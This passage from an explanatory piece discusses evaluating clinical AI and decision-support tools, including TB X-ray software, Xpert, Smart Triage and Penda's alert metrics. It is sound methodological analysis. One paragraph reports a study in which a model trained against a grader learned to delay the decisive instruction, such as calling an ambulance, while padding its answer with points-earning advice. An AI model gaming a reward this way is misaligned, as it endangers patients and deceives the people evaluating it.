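Health workers in poor countries prescribe antibiotics to many children who don't need them, partly because they can't tell which infections are bacterial. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, tested ePOCT+, a tablet program that shows health workers which signs to check and which tests to do, then suggests a treatment. It follows fixed rules instead of using a language model, but evaluators face the same problem because nobody knows which children had bacterial infections.

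The researchers randomised 40 health facilities, 20 to use ePOCT+ and 20 to continue as usual, and included 44,306 consultations. The ePOCT+ facilities also received rapid blood tests, devices that measure blood oxygen, and regular mentoring. About a week after each consultation, staff asked parents whether their child had recovered.

| | ePOCT+ | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed an antibiotic at the first visit | 23.2% | 70.1% |
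| Not cured or improved by day 7, or unexpectedly in hospital | 3.7% | 3.8% |

About two-thirds of the children who would normally have received an antibiotic did not get one at the first visit, and the children did no worse as a group. So most of those prescriptions were unnecessary, at least for recovery within a week. The researchers could conclude this without working out what was wrong with any child.

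This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new approach is acceptably close to the old one, not whether it is better. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 1.3 times as many failures, and planned for 37,620 patients so they could rule out a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 3.9%. The measured ratio was 0.97, with a range of 0.85 to 1.10, well below the limit of 1.3.

The antibiotic figures are probably too favourable, because they cover only consultations that health workers completed in the program, which they didn't use for about a quarter of the children. When the researchers assumed that all of those children had received antibiotics, the gap shrank from 46 percentage points to 34, which is still a very large reduction.

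Observers also sat in on consultations at 18 of the facilities. According to *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a review of such trials, health workers checked an average of 46% of the important signs with ePOCT+ and 26% without it. *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* reports an adjusted difference of 15 percentage points and notes that thoroughness remained low in both groups. As at Penda, consultations improved, but any change in patients' outcomes was too small to detect.

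A predecessor of the program had done better. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* reports a trial comparing it with another electronic algorithm among 3,739 feverish children in Dar es Salaam. By day 7, it had reduced clinical failures by 43%. Researchers supervised that trial more closely, and a tool may achieve less in ordinary facilities, where health workers are free not to use it.

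Rwandan researchers are evaluating ePOCT+ with a weaker design. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* describes 32 health centres that the team assigned to the program or a comparison group by geography, not at random. If one area has more malaria, for example, recovery could differ for reasons unrelated to the program. The team partly addresses this by introducing the program at the comparison centres after five months and comparing each centre with its own past.

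### When the outcome is too rare

In *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues (2025) followed 157,677 sick children under five at 172 facilities in India and Tanzania. Some facilities received pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger or toe and measure blood oxygen. Others, in Tanzania, received oximeters and a rule-based decision support program, and the rest continued their usual care.

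The main outcome was a severe complication within seven days, defined as death, hospitalisation more than a day after the visit, or hospitalisation without a referral. The researchers expected a rate of 1.1%, based on the Dar es Salaam trial, and designed their study to detect a 30% relative fall. The actual rate in the comparison group was 0.16% (93 of 57,506). At that rate, detecting the same relative fall would take about 185,000 children across two groups, before allowing for clustering or loss to follow-up.

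Complications were slightly more common with the tools. Among children aged two months and over, there were 143 complications in 56,968 children with oximeters and 77 in 54,318 without. The oximeters may have done some harm, for instance by falsely reassuring health workers about a very sick child whose oxygen level was normal. But most of the increase came from hospitalisations without a referral, and health workers with the tools referred more children. If a referral wasn't recorded, a child who went to hospital on a health worker's advice would count as a complication. Some of the apparent harm may therefore be appropriate referrals that weren't recorded.

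The tools' benefit also depended on what happened after the visit. Oximeters alone identified 170 children aged two months and over with dangerously low oxygen. Health workers urgently referred 30 of them, nine went to hospital, four were admitted, and hospital records show that one received oxygen. An accurate measurement could do little for the others, so a lack of benefit in such a trial doesn't mean that the tool was inaccurate.

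### Finding the patients again

All of these trials depended on research staff whose job was to find patients. The table compares their results with the calls Penda routinely makes.

| | How staff followed up | Patients whose outcome they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Penda's ordinary service | Phone calls after eight days | 38% |
| Penda trial | Calls on days 3 and 14, repeated daily if nobody answered | 99% |
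| ePOCT+ trial, Tanzania | Up to five calls, then a home visit, around day 7 | 86% with ePOCT+, 84% without |
| Oximeter trial, India and Tanzania | Calls, then a community visit, for day 7 | 94% to 97% |

The Penda figure is so high partly because the trial excluded anyone unwilling or unable to take a call. In Tanzania, the researchers enrolled children with no phone number on file, who made up one in six.

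Losing track of even a small share of patients can matter when treatment failures are rare. At Penda, staff lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. If one in five of them had a treatment failure, ten times the usual rate, that would add 12 failures to the AI group and six to the other. This would not change the conclusion, but the difference of six is almost as large as the difference of eight between the groups in the raw count.

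### Which outcome to measure

Agweyu and colleagues argue that there is no agreed main outcome for a tool that advises on everything. Control of one disease, such as diabetes, would capture only a small part of what the tool does, and deaths and hospitalisations are too rare to serve as the main outcome. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care have illnesses that pass without treatment, so even much better reasoning may barely change how they fare.

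*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Measures that clearly reflect the model's effect tend to matter less to patients, while many other things influence the outcomes that matter most, such as deaths. Beynon and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to use more common clinical outcomes. Responding to the Penda result, Pkhakadze argues more bluntly that negative results must be investigated rather than dismissed.

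Trials can instead measure the quality of care. Decentrialz's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Model (LLM)-Enabled Nurse Treatment Planning* lists an Indian trial, with a planned enrolment of 672 patients, that compares nurses who use a language model with doctors on scores for clinical quality. A trial that small is affordable, but in Kano the quality ratings depended on which physicians gave them.

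In that Nigerian study, Abaluck and colleagues also tried to measure how serious each mistake was. Physicians estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose under each care plan, using a scale the researchers had built from published figures on disease and treatment. Every patient contributes information this way, including the great majority who are not harmed. The AI reduced the share of plans with the largest expected losses from 2.9% by about one percentage point, and the evidence for even that was borderline. The estimates are still opinions, but they give more weight to a fatal mistake than to a missing line in the notes.

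The ePOCT+ trial avoided much of the difficulty by measuring antibiotic prescribing, a common decision that matters in itself because unnecessary antibiotics breed resistant bacteria, and by using recovery to check that the change in prescribing was safe. This works only for tools with such a specific aim. A trial of a general adviser like AI Consult could instead enrol patients who are more likely to do badly, such as newborns or adults with several illnesses. According to the sample-size table, if 10% of them would otherwise have a treatment failure, a trial of about 10,700 patients could detect the one-in-five reduction that would take 58,000 patients at the rate Penda saw. The result would apply only to similar patients, but good advice matters most for them.

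## Time to diagnosis and other measures of speed

Most clinics can't enrol 10,000 patients and trace them afterwards, but almost any clinic can measure how long patients wait for treatment. Its registers already hold the dates of each patient's first visit and start of treatment, and calculating the interval takes no specialist training. Software that scores an X-ray within minutes also seems bound to shorten the wait, so deployers often offer a shorter time to diagnosis as evidence that a tool works.

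A trial of TB testing at 20 Ugandan health centres shows how much easier it is to collect treatment dates than patient outcomes. In *Impact of a multicomponent strategy including decentralized molecular testing for tuberculosis*, Katamba, Mochizuki and colleagues (2024) took diagnoses and treatment dates for 10,644 adults from the centres' registers. To learn who had died, they phoned patients or relatives up to six times, then sent community health workers to their homes, and still had no answer for about one person in eight.

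Time to diagnosis is still only a proxy measure, and it can improve while patients do worse.

### The Malawi trial

*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports PROSPECT, a trial of X-ray software that mainly measured speed. At a primary care clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, the researchers randomised 1,462 adults with a cough into three groups. The first group received the clinic's ordinary care. The second was offered an HIV test and help with starting HIV treatment. The third was offered the same, plus a chest X-ray scored by version 5 of CAD4TB. Patients who scored 45 or more were also offered an Xpert sputum test. On day 56 the researchers saw as many patients as they could find and tested their sputum, whatever their earlier results.

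| | Ordinary care | HIV testing | HIV testing and X-ray software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started TB treatment by day 56 | 5 (1.1%) | 8 (1.6%) | 15 (3.0%) |
| Median days to treatment | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Started treatment the same day | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Untreated TB on day 56 | 2 of 382 (0.5%) | 4 of 414 (1.0%) | 2 of 410 (0.5%) |
| Deaths | 3 of 420 | 3 of 450 | 4 of 450 |

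The median wait fell from 11 days to 1, but only five people started treatment under ordinary care. The median of five waits is the third longest, so the 11-day figure is one person's wait.

The researchers also report a hazard ratio of 2.86 (plausible range 1.04 to 7.87) for the software group against ordinary care. Here the hazard ratio compares the rates at which patients not yet on TB treatment started it in the two groups. When events are this rare, the ratio hardly depends on when they happen. Dividing the share of patients treated in the software group by the share under ordinary care also gives 2.86, and the hazard ratio would have been much the same if all 15 patients treated in the software group had waited until day 50. The ratio is therefore evidence that more people started treatment, but not that they started sooner. The better evidence of speed is that 6 of those 15 started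 the same day, while none of the five treated under ordinary care did.

Treating ten more patients in the software group would be good news if ordinary care had missed such patients. Because the researchers allocated patients at random, the ordinary-care group should then have had about ten similar patients still untreated on day 56. The sputum tests found only two untreated cases in each group.

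MacPherson and colleagues write that the reason is unclear and may be chance, given how few cases there were. Missing data could also explain part of it, since 91 of the 473 patients under ordinary care had no TB result on day 56. Some of the extra diagnoses may have been false positives. In the software group, 12 of 279 sputum tests were positive. If Xpert wrongly flags one healthy person in 100, about three of those 12 did not have TB.

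The researchers had expected 17% of patients to start TB treatment, but only 2% did. With so few cases, the trial could have detected only a very large difference in deaths.

### What else changed

The comparison with ordinary care measures the combined effect of the software and HIV testing. Compared with the middle group, which is a closer match, the software group had a hazard ratio of 1.89, with a plausible range of 0.80 to 4.46, so the software may have added nothing. Half of the total fall in the median, the drop from 11 days to 6, occurred in the middle group, which had no X-rays from the study, though that figure is based on eight people.

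Even this comparison does not isolate the software. The third group also had study radiographers and a sputum test on the spot, while the other groups relied on clinic staff to think of ordering a test. The software scored 68% of the people it assessed at 45 or above, so it ruled out fewer than a third of them. MacPherson and colleagues point out that the clinic would have tested a similar share of patients if it had consistently followed the national guidelines. Much of the gain may therefore have come from testing more sputum, which the clinic could have done without software. A fourth group, in which everyone with a cough had an Xpert test, would have helped to show whether this was the case.

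The X-ray package cost about $20 more per patient than ordinary care, compared with about $4 for HIV testing alone. Patients' ratings of their own health improved by the same small amount in both groups.

A later Malawian trial also tested a package, and its researchers could partly identify which component was responsible for the effect. Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Tuberculosis Diagnosis With Computer-aided Chest X-ray and Urine Lipoarabinomannan in Adults*, studied 415 adults with HIV admitted to a hospital in Zomba. On randomly chosen days, new patients had an X-ray scored by CAD4TB and two urine tests for TB, in addition to usual care. Of these patients, 22% started TB treatment in hospital, compared with 11.5% of those admitted on other days.

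The software seems to have contributed little to this increase. Burke and colleagues attribute it mainly to one of the urine tests. The hospital already had this test, and national guidelines recommended it for every such patient, but staff had used it for only 38% of those in usual care. Treatment was not noticeably faster either. Eight patients in the enhanced group and five in usual care began treatment within 24 hours. By day 56, 54 patients in the enhanced group and 52 in usual care had died.

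### A shorter wait with more missed cases

Suppose a district tries an old and a new pathway for diagnosing TB, each on 1,000 people with a cough, 100 of whom have TB. The old pathway finds 50 of them, after a median of 11 days. The new one, which uses X-ray software, finds 40 after a median of one day and wrongly tells the other 60 that they don't have TB.

| | Old pathway | New pathway |
|---|---|---|
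| Found by day 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Found by day 7 | 15 | 40 |
| Found by day 14 | 30 | 40 |
| Found by day 28 | 45 | 40 |
| Found by day 56 | 50 | 40 |
| Median wait among those found | 11 days | 1 day |
| Missed | 50 | 60 |

The median time to diagnosis falls by ten days while the number of missed cases rises from 50 to 60. People who are never diagnosed have no diagnosis date, so they are left out of the calculation. A clinic could shorten its median by giving up on the patients who take longest to diagnose.

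*Time to Treatment and Patient Outcomes among TB Suspects* reports data from a Johannesburg clinic that used Xpert at the point of care. Of the 50 patients with a positive Xpert result, 48 started treatment, at a median of 0 days. Culture later found TB in another 20 patients whom Xpert had missed. Only 14 of those started treatment within six months, at a median of 144 days. An evaluator who looked only at patients with a positive Xpert result would have reported a median delay of 0 days and left out the much longer waits among patients Xpert missed.

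A better measure is the share of all enrolled patients whom the clinic correctly diagnoses by a fixed day. By day 56, the clinic has correctly diagnosed 50 of 1,000 patients (5%) on the old pathway and 40 of 1,000 (4%) on the new one. Evaluators can compare the two shares without knowing who is sick if they assign patients to the pathways at random.

The cutoff day has to be late enough for the slower pathway to finish. On day 7, the new pathway is ahead by 4% to 1.5%. Evaluators should also choose the cutoff before they see any results. *Impact of Xpert MTB/RIF for TB Diagnosis in a Primary Care Clinic* describes a Cape Town trial that set out to measure the share of patients with confirmed TB who had not started the right treatment within two months. The researchers extended the limit to three months during the analysis because some diagnoses had come late. Their reason was sensible, but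 a change at that stage can bias the result. The denominator also included only patients with confirmed TB, so anyone the tests had missed did not count as a failure.

The word "correctly" matters as much as the fixed day. If the new pathway also starts 30 healthy people on TB drugs on the first day, it has treated 70 people, or 7% of those enrolled, and its median wait is still one day. These mistakes make it look better than the old pathway on both speed and numbers treated. Counting only patients whose TB a laboratory has confirmed removes most of this problem, but also leaves out real cases that the laboratory can't detect.

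Such mistakes may account for some of the extra treatment in Zomba. The urine test that led to most of the extra treatment was positive in 29 of 201 patients, but a second urine test on the same samples was positive in only nine, and only three were positive on both. Sputum cultures grew the TB bacterium in 8 of 226 patients. Sputum culture misses TB in many people with HIV, who often have it outside the lungs, and the second urine test proved unreliable. Even so, it is hard to be confident that all the additional patients treated had TB.

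The fixed-day share shows which pathway finds more people, but not how many people both miss. Measuring that requires testing patients who have no diagnosis, as MacPherson and colleagues did on day 56. Testing a random sample of them would be cheaper, with the results weighted in the same way as sputum tests of people with low scores. *Implementation Research to Inform the Use of Xpert MTB/RIF* describes a limited check of this kind at primary care facilities that used X-rays to decide who had an Xpert test. Patients with confirmed TB started treatment after a median of one day. Staff also used microscopy to test sputum from 2,304 patients with normal X-rays and found TB in eight. The software had scored all eight as normal, though a radiographer thought four of the images looked like TB. Microscopy misses many cases, so the real number was probably higher.

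Whether a faster pathway that misses more people is worse depends on how soon the people the software missed come back, which a clinic with little follow-up rarely knows. If each missed person in the example is counted as waiting for the whole study period, the average person with TB goes untreated for about 35 days on the old pathway and 34 on the new, faster one over 56 days, but for about 97 and 109 days over six months.

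### When the clock starts

Suppose the Kenyan man with the three-week cough first visits the clinic on 1 March. The software clears him, and the clinical officer sends him home with antibiotics. He returns on 1 May, much worse, and a sputum test is positive the next day. His time to diagnosis is 62 days if the clinic counts from his first visit, but only one day if it counts from the visit at which he was tested. Counting from the later visit would hide the delay that followed the software's mistake and make the clinic look efficient.

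Researchers also use late starting points. Di Tanna, Khaki and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Xpert MTB/RIF on clinical outcomes in routine care settings*, pooled patient data from five trials that compared Xpert with microscopy. They measured time to diagnosis from specimen collection to the laboratory result. The median was half a day for both tests. This is a fair measure of a laboratory, but it omits any wait before a patient gives sputum or before the result reaches someone who can act on it.

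Evaluators make a different error when they measure survival from the date of diagnosis. Suppose a woman has drug-resistant TB that the available drugs can't cure, and she will die 300 days after her cough begins. If a clinic diagnoses her on day 200, she survives for 100 days after diagnosis. If new software leads to a diagnosis on day 110, she survives for 190 days after diagnosis and counts as alive at six months, even though she dies on the same day. The 90 days by which the software brings the diagnosis forward are called lead time. Counting survival from enrolment removes this error.

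A more sensitive test can also raise the survival rate among diagnosed patients simply by adding milder cases. Suppose microscopy finds 80 patients and eight of them (10%) die. If a better test finds the same 80 and another 20 who would have recovered anyway, the death rate falls to 8%, although the same eight patients die.

In the Xpert trials, the death rate among the 5,797 people who started TB treatment was a third lower with Xpert than with microscopy (hazard ratio 0.67, plausible range 0.50 to 0.90). Randomisation protects only the comparison of everyone tested, in which 4.5% died within six months with Xpert and 5.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Di Tanna and colleagues suggest that Xpert may have caught people earlier or lost fewer mild cases before treatment, or that the treated groups differed in some way that wasn't measured. They treat the lower death rate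 among treated patients as a hypothesis to test.

### Antibiotics for sick children

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can kill a child within hours, so time is a more natural measure for tools that sort sick children. *Evaluation of a digital triage platform in Uganda* (Lee, Dunsmuir and colleagues, 2020) describes a digital triage project that targeted time to antibiotics. *Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program for children* (Ansermino, Pillay and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure at four public hospitals in Kenya and Uganda.

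With Smart Triage, a health worker enters a child's signs on a tablet, and a nine-variable model estimates the risk that the child will need admission. The caregiver then wears a red, yellow or green lanyard with a Bluetooth tag that tracks the family through the hospital. One hospital in each country used the system and another served as a comparison. The main outcome was the time from arrival to intravenous antibiotics, among children who received them.

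| | Kenya, Smart Triage: before and after | Kenya, comparison: before and after | Uganda, Smart Triage: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for antibiotics (minutes) | 115 and 123 | 239 and 261 | 255 and 239 |
| Children given antibiotics | 7.6% and 4.0% | 2.9% and 2.9% | 20.9% and 14.1% |
| Deaths within seven days | 29 of 2,856 and 10 of 3,428 | 11 of 2,520 and 10 of 3,177 | 11 of 1,408 and 4 of 1,903 |

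The paper's main result for Kenya is that the wait fell by 98 minutes, or 57%, but the table shows it rising by eight minutes. Both figures come from the same data. The 98 minutes is the drop along a trend line fitted to the period after the launch, from 171 minutes to 73. The wait had jumped by about 74 minutes at the launch, which Ansermino and colleagues attribute to staff shortages over the December holidays, so the later fall could be an effect of Smart Triage, a recovery from the shortages, or both. Waits at the comparison hospital lengthened over the same period, which is evidence in the tool's favour. In Uganda, an early improvement did not last.

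Waits had been falling before either hospital had the tool, by 57 minutes at the Kenyan hospital that later used it and by 133 minutes at the comparison hospital. Timekeepers in the treatment rooms logged every dose, and the researchers suspect that collecting the data changed how staff worked. If a clinic starts timing its staff on the day it installs new software, it will probably credit the software with some of the effect of the timing.

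The median wait for antibiotics leaves out any child who needed them but did not get them. Antibiotic use fell by almost half at the Kenyan hospital and by a third at the Ugandan one. Smart Triage may have spared children who didn't need the drugs, but it may also have put some septic children in the green queue. The median wait can't distinguish these possibilities.

The fall in deaths is reassuring. The counts imply a fall of about 71% in Kenya, although the paper's summary gives 25%, and a table appears to have two percentages swapped. But the study compared two periods, partly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of children admitted to the Kenyan hospital also fell by nearly half, so the children who came later may have been less ill to begin with. Ansermino and colleagues also advise caution about the deaths because they were a secondary outcome.

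Smart Triage also came with a quality improvement programme. Staff received weekly reports on waiting times, the hospitals set aside benches for emergencies, and the Ugandan hospital installed a drug cabinet that staff could open after hours. Many of the remaining delays happened because drugs were out of stock, there were too few staff, or families couldn't pay. Time to antibiotics depends on the pharmacy as much as on triage, so this measure can make a triage tool look better or worse than it is.

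### The Xpert precedent

Evaluators of AI tools can learn from Xpert, a TB test that the World Health Organization first recommended in 2010. It gives a result within two hours and finds many cases that microscopy misses. One widely cited model had estimated that an accurate rapid test, available in clinics and hospitals, would prevent about 10% of TB deaths.

The trials did not clearly confirm this. *Variation in the observed effect of Xpert MTB/RIF testing for tuberculosis* (Ochodo, Kalema and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight studies. All eight found fewer deaths with Xpert, with reductions of 6% to 40%, but only two of the reductions were statistically significant. One appeared only in a subgroup of patients with advanced HIV. The other, from Brazil, counted deaths among patients already diagnosed with TB, so it had the problem of milder cases described above.

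The simplest explanation is that faster testing did not lead to faster treatment. In the pooled data, patients started TB treatment after a median of four days with Xpert and five with microscopy, and there was no difference after adjustment. Clinicians were already treating many patients on suspicion alone. In a trial in four African countries, they gave TB drugs without laboratory confirmation to 26% of patients in the microscopy group and 17% in the Xpert group. Xpert often gave clinicians a laboratory result to justify treatment without changing when it started. *Impact of Xpert MTB/RIF Testing on Tuberculosis Management and Outcomes* found the same pattern at a Ugandan hospital, where Xpert shortened the time to detection but not the time to treatment, and deaths within two months were similar.

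Ochodo and colleagues add that the trials improved the care of the comparison groups. All eight studies used laboratories with high standards. Some added X-rays and cultures that patients would not normally have had, and several paid for transport or visited people at home. Patients who would otherwise have gone undiagnosed got treatment, so there was less for Xpert to improve.

The trials were also small for detecting an effect on deaths. Di Tanna and colleagues calculate that detecting a 12% reduction in deaths, their best estimate of the effect, would take about 16,000 people in each group, even in a population where 8% would otherwise die. Also, no test could help people with TB who never reached a clinic.

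Katamba and colleagues designed the Ugandan trial to avoid several of these problems. Ten health centres continued routine care, without extra X-rays or visits. The other ten received Xpert machines, reorganised their work so patients could start treatment the same day, and gave staff feedback on their performance. These centres treated 56% more people for confirmed TB within 14 days than the routine-care centres. Their death rate was 23% lower, but the plausible range ran from 53% lower to 28% higher.

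Subgroup results from the two sets of trials conflict. In the earlier pooled data, deaths were clearly lower with Xpert only among people with HIV. In Uganda, deaths were half as common with Xpert among people without HIV, and slightly more common with Xpert among people with HIV. At least one of these patterns is probably due to chance, so a programme that used either to choose whom to test could easily choose wrongly.

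The evidence as a whole points to a modest benefit that no single trial has been large enough to establish. A benefit from X-ray software is likely to be even harder to establish, because most programmes use the software before the same sputum test. It can save lives mainly by getting that test to people who would otherwise never have had it. Saving a day for people the clinic would have tested anyway is unlikely to change much.

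### When speed is a fair proxy

Speed is a good proxy for health outcomes when delay itself causes harm. An hour matters for a child with sepsis. In TB, a ten-day delay usually matters much less than a 144-day one, though an untreated patient can infect other people.

For speed to be a useful measure, earlier diagnosis must also be likely to lead to effective treatment. Katamba and colleagues argue that future trials of TB tests at health centres should measure detection and the start of treatment, because no single trial is likely to settle the effect on deaths. This is reasonable for TB because the drugs cure most patients, so treating one more person correctly is almost certainly a gain. Their outcome, treatment for confirmed TB within 14 days, avoids most of the problems above because it requires a laboratory result and has a fixed deadline. It was also the cheap part of their trial.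 The argument is weaker where many of the positive results are doubtful, as in Zomba.

*Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology alone* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) reports more on how many cases X-ray software found than on how quickly it found them. The trial screened 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa with version 7 of CAD4TB. It compared the software alone with a two-step approach that gave people with middling scores a blood test for inflammation before any sputum test. The software alone found 69 of the 73 cases that either approach detected, at $5,454 per case, and the two-step approach found 60, at $7,486. The only measure of time was how many people were on treatment by day 56, which was 70 of the 78 people found to have TB. This doesn't measure how many people with TB had low scores and went home untested.

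Speed is safest as a measure when a tool changes only the order of the work. Suppose a radiologist reads every X-ray, and software moves the suspicious ones to the top of the pile. No patient is left out of the comparison, and the software can't add a false diagnosis unless its ranking sways the radiologist. The evaluator can then compare waiting times for everyone who turns out to have TB. Those whom the software ranked low will wait longer than before, and an average can hide these delays, so the evaluator should report their waits separately.

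## Monitoring a tool in use without knowing the right answers

A study ends after a few months, but the clinic keeps using the tool. Over time, the maker updates the software, the clinic buys a new X-ray machine, malaria cases rise in the rainy season, and staff work around alerts that annoy them. Any of these can change how often the tool is wrong. Most clinics can't repeat an accuracy study after each change, so they have to rely on data the software and staff already record.

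### Running the tool silently

In shadow mode, a tool processes live cases and logs its output without showing it to clinicians. A clinic that ran a tool this way for a few weeks before launch would learn how many alerts its officers will get and how long each one takes to arrive. Penda's alerts became slow only when many officers used the tool at once. Testing had not revealed this fault, but a full-scale run in shadow mode probably would have.

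A silent run also records what clinicians decide without seeing the tool's output. After launch, a clinician may agree with the tool only because they saw its answer first.

Throughout its 2025 study, Penda ran the tool in shadow mode for officers without AI, so Korom and colleagues could count the alerts those officers would have received. The first alert was red in 45% to 50% of these officers' visits throughout the study. Among officers who saw the alerts, the share fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues conclude that these officers were learning to avoid common mistakes. The officers may also have been learning what to write in a note to avoid a red alert, and the log doesn't show how much each kind of learning contributed to the drop.

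Silent alerts raise an ethical problem too. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer who was working without AI. The hidden tool had logged several red alerts recommending that the heart and lungs be examined more closely. Nobody knows whether the officer would have acted on them. A clinic that uses shadow mode should decide beforehand whether anyone will read the log in time to step in, even though stepping in would spoil the comparison.

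### The share of patients flagged

The share of patients a tool flags is easy to count, and a sudden change is a sign of trouble. The table uses the earlier example of a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 coughing adults have TB and the X-ray software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

| 1,000 patients in a month | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
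| Software works as before | 90 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 27.0% |
| Sensitivity falls to 70% | 70 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 25.0% |
| Sensitivity falls to 45% | 45 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 22.5% |
| Software unchanged, half as many patients have TB | 45 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 23.5% |

Chance alone would move the monthly share of people flagged between about 24% and 30%, so the clinic would not notice if sensitivity fell to 70% and the tool missed 20 more people a month. It would notice a fall to 45%, but a drop in TB would look much the same. On the village screening day, where nearly everyone flagged is healthy, halving the sensitivity would lower the share only from 20.7% to 20.3%.

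Running a fixed set of old cases through the tool every month helps to tell these explanations apart. If its answers to those cases change, the tool has changed; otherwise, the patients or the X-ray machine probably have. This check doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it can't show whether a changed tool is worse.

Monitoring matters most for language models that run on a company's servers, because the company can update the model without changing the product's name. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which an AI grader checked possible errors in notes written by three commercial products. Changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Penda's red alerts could likewise double overnight without any change in what the clinical officers did.

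### What Penda's alert colours measure

Penda's tool produces more than 8,000 responses a day. Managers summarize them with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last response in any category was red. For example, an officer might prescribe an antibiotic for a cold and get a red alert. The visit is left in red if the officer keeps the prescription, but if the officer deletes it, the software checks again and will probably return green.

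At the start of the study, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then told each officer who had the AI their own rate and which tenth of their peers they fell in, alongside the coaching and repairs described earlier. The rate fell to 20% among those officers and stayed at about 40% among the others.

The physicians who rated the visits did not see the colours, so Korom and colleagues could check whether the two agreed.

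| Visits in which physicians found an error | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

In three of the four categories, visits with a worse colour had more errors. In the fourth, the choice of tests, the colour made no difference. Few visits ended red in that category, so the 29% is uncertain, but many ended yellow or green, and their error rates were nearly the same. A manager who used the colours to decide which officers needed training in ordering tests would be choosing almost at random.

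The green column also shows how many errors the tool misses, as judged by the physicians. The published margins of error imply that about one visit in nine ended red for diagnosis, and that these visits contained roughly a sixth of all the diagnostic errors. Green visits contained more than a quarter. Even if officers had corrected every visit that ended red, most of the diagnostic errors would have remained.

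### When the measure becomes a target

An officer ranked by their left-in-red rate can lower it by improving care or by rewording the note until the alert goes away. In a hypothetical example, half of red visits and a quarter of other visits contain an error.

| Per 100 visits | Left in red | Errors in red visits | Errors in other visits | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ranking | 40 | 20 of 40 | 15 of 60 (25%) | 35 |
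| Officers correct the care | 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 80 (25%) | 30 |
| Officers correct only the note | 20 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 80 (31%) | 35 |

The managers' figure halves in both cases. A clinic could tell the two cases apart by checking whether errors become more common in visits that did not end red. The check has to use a source other than the note, such as pharmacy records or a second examination.

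Officers can also avoid the tool's alerts by giving worse care. One officer at Penda complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. An officer worried about the ranking might switch to tablets, which the patient would vomit up.

By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the officers with AI had a rate of 0%. This is probably too low, because the expert panel in the later trial judged about 4% of red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and officers should overrule those. The highest rates had begun to rise again, so the ranking may have had the least effect on the officers Penda most wanted to reach.

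Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a score becomes part of the treatment once people use it to change a system. They are writing about AI models that grade other AI models, but the left-in-red rate became part of the treatment in the same way when Penda began sending out rankings. In one of their examples, a model trained to collect points for each item in a good medical answer learned to put off the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the points with extra advice. In another, new instructions cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points, as scored by an AI grader, but also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They recommend that assessors who had no part in choosing a change should test it on cases not used to develop it.

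Only officers with AI received rankings, so some of the improvement at Penda may have come from officers being compared with their colleagues. Penda could have tested this by running the AI in shadow mode for some of the other officers and ranking them on alerts they never saw.

### Acceptance is not accuracy

Many deployers track how often clinicians follow a tool's advice. In the randomised trial at Penda, where nobody rewarded officers for following the tool's advice, Agweyu and colleagues had the expert panel judge 1,000 red alerts.

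| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts | What the officer did | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | Followed it partly | 573 |
| Neutral | 40 | Did not follow it | 232 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 | | |

Officers fully followed only a fifth of the alerts, but the panel approved of 92% of the advice, so a manager could not have judged its quality by how often officers followed it. The panel also judged the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. Officers had ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the 716.

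Officers may fail to follow good advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. At Penda, some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the alert came too late. A clinic would learn more by asking officers for a one-word reason each time they dismiss an alert.

High acceptance of a tool's advice is just as hard to interpret. Health workers in Kano often took its advice with little benefit, and in the review of 1,469 visits, Agweyu and colleagues found that officers had also adopted harmful advice.

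Penda's officers could also rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They rated 12.5% of the responses and gave 94.5% of those a thumbs-up. The thumbs-down share was about 13% in the first two weeks, while Penda was still adjusting the tool's instructions, and 4% to 7% afterwards. Ratings can therefore reveal a badly adjusted tool quickly, but they can't show whether its advice is correct, because the officers rating the advice are the ones whose mistakes the tool should catch.

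Agreement with staff has the same weakness, because a tool that matches their judgements will repeat their mistakes. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a fever-monitoring system in four districts whose output closely matched the judgements of Village Health Teams, who are community volunteers.

### Incident reports and disease registers

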